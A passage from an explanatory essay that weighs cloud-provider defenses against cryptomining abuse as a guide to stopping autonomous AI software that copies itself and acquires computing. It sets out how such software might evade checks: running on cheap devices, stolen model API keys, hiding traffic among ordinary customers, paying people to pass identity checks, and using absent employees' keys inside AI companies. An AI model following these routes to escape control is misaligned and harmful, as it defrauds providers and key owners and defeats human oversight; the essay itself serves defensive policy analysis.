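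Running a model on household devices is very slow. Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a larger model across them at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer, a page or two of text, takes 43 minutes, and a long coding job of 100,000 tokens would take three days. Software running this way might be hard to remove, but it would be much slower than software running on a graphics processor, so it would still benefit from access to one in the cloud.

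LLMjacking is a faster way around the shortage. An agent can run on a small, cheap instance and call a large model with a stolen key. The person who attacked Perplexity wanted this kind of access. The agent would then depend on a company that can read its calls and cut it off. This is a serious weakness, though a supply of stolen keys would reduce it.

### Where miners and AI software differ

Even if AI agents could do everything miners did, the checks might work better or worse against them than against miners, because the agents would use the computing for a different purpose. Five differences could affect how well the checks work.

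| | Cryptomining | AI software running itself | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Regular contact with a mining pool | Similar to that of many honest AI customers | Strengthens it |
| Hardware | Almost any processor | Graphics processors, or access to a model elsewhere | Weakens it |
| Need for profit | Pointless once an account costs more than it earns | Computing may be useful even at a loss | Strengthens it |
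| Honest payment | Loses money at list prices | Possible if the software can earn enough | Strengthens it |
| Someone to arrest | The miner | Perhaps an operator, perhaps nobody | Strengthens it |

Detectors that look for contact with a mining pool would miss a copied AI model, as they miss LLMjacking. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Сизов quotes, argues that a network of AI agents could hide its model traffic among ordinary customers' traffic, especially if it ran inside the victims' own networks. A provider would have to rely on the account's behavior, which produces false alerts when real abuse is rare.

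Hardware is the one difference that clearly helps the provider, and it is a reason to keep strict quotas on graphics processors even if quotas on ordinary instances are generous. This helps only with new or small accounts, because an intruder in the account of a company that already runs 200 graphics processors inherits that company's quota. Smaller models are also becoming more capable, so the software needs less hardware.

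Several of the cheaper defenses relied on the miners' need for profit. A ten-cent cost for opening an account would have made PurpleUrchin unprofitable, but it would hardly deter software that uses the account to keep itself running and has some money from elsewhere. Slowing every job would also harm an agent less than it would harm a miner with tight deadlines.

Unpaid bills helped stop Ho and Parks. Mining couldn't cover a cloud provider's list prices, but AI software might earn more than it spends on computing. At $4 an hour, a graphics processor costs about $2,900 a month, which the software could plausibly earn by writing code for strangers. If it paid on time, the provider's billing software would have no missed payments to flag.

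If autonomous AI software rented its own cloud computing, the provider might not consider the use unauthorized, because it would have sold an instance at the normal price. Nobody would have authorized the software to buy the instance, but cloud providers' checks weren't designed to find out whether a customer's program has its owner's permission to run. The software would also need a way to receive and spend money, so the bank that opens its account may be a more useful obstacle than the cloud provider.

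Arrests matter because they stop the person as well as the account. Ho couldn't open another AWS account from prison. Closing an account used by AI software doesn't stop any other copies of the software, and those copies have no career or family to lose. There may still be a person behind the software. ROME's trainers could change its training, and someone gave the agent that attacked Perplexity its target. But if software keeps running after its operator has lost control of it, arresting the operator won't stop it.

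Four of the five differences therefore make the mining record look too optimistic as a guide to AI software. The hardware requirement has the opposite effect, and for the next few years it could easily outweigh the other four, because software that can't get a suitable processor can't benefit from its other advantages.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

One possible remedy is to make customers prove who they are before they can rent anything. On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind, which it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). It would require US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report the use of their services for training large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce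 Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). (IaaS, infrastructure as a service, is the industry's name for renting out instances and similar resources.)

Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that providers would face audits, would need advance government approval for their identity programs, and would have to report warning signs. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions.

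The department doesn't seem to have adopted or formally withdrawn the rule since then. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the rule to two executive orders, a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks and President Biden's later order on AI. President Trump signed the 2021 order at the end of his first term and revoked the AI order in January 2025, so the identity checks may have a firmer political basis than the reports on AI training.

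As written, the rule would probably have missed all three convicted miners. It applies to foreign customers, and Parks and Armbrust are Americans who rented or hijacked American services. Ho was a foreigner, but he signed up as Marc Merrill, an American, and a provider that believed him would have had no reason to apply the checks for foreign customers. A rule aimed at foreign customers works only if the provider can tell who is foreign, which requires checking everybody to some extent.

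An identity check on all customers would work better. Parks could still have used his own name, but his provider could have linked his five accounts and refused the next one. PurpleUrchin would have needed a separate identity for each of its 130,000 accounts, which would surely have cost more than the accounts could earn. Identity checks work best against this kind of mass sign-up, and the ten-account calculation suggests they would be similarly useful against AI software that relies on having many accounts.

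Stolen identities are harder for identity checks to catch. Ho was already forging driving licenses, so he could probably have supplied a photo of one. A live video call might have stopped him, since he would have had to look like Merrill. Such a call is less certain to stop an AI agent every year, as image and video generation improves.

An agent could also pay a person to complete the identity check. The AI Security Institute expected these checks to be a serious barrier for AI systems "without human enablers", but enablers may not be hard to find if the job is to hold up a passport for $50. The provider and police would then have a real name to investigate, which a good forgery wouldn't give them, so the check would be useful even if it didn't keep the agent out, provided that somebody followed up.

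A sign-up check does not stop anyone from using hijacked accounts or stolen keys to AI models. Asking the verified owner to confirm unusually large orders would probably have caught more of the recent large thefts than any check at sign-up.

It would also put the burden on the honest users who can best bear it. A company with a long-established account can usually have an employee confirm a large order, but a student without a passport or a bank card can't always pass a sign-up check. A law requiring documents from everyone would apply even to people who want one small machine for an afternoon.

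Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told a reporter that unauthorized copying may be most likely inside AI companies, according to Сизов. The processors are already there, the software already runs well on them, and an agent could look up which employees are on vacation and use their keys. An identity check would confirm that the keys belong to real employees, so to catch the agent, the company would have to notice that the keys were being used while their owners were away.
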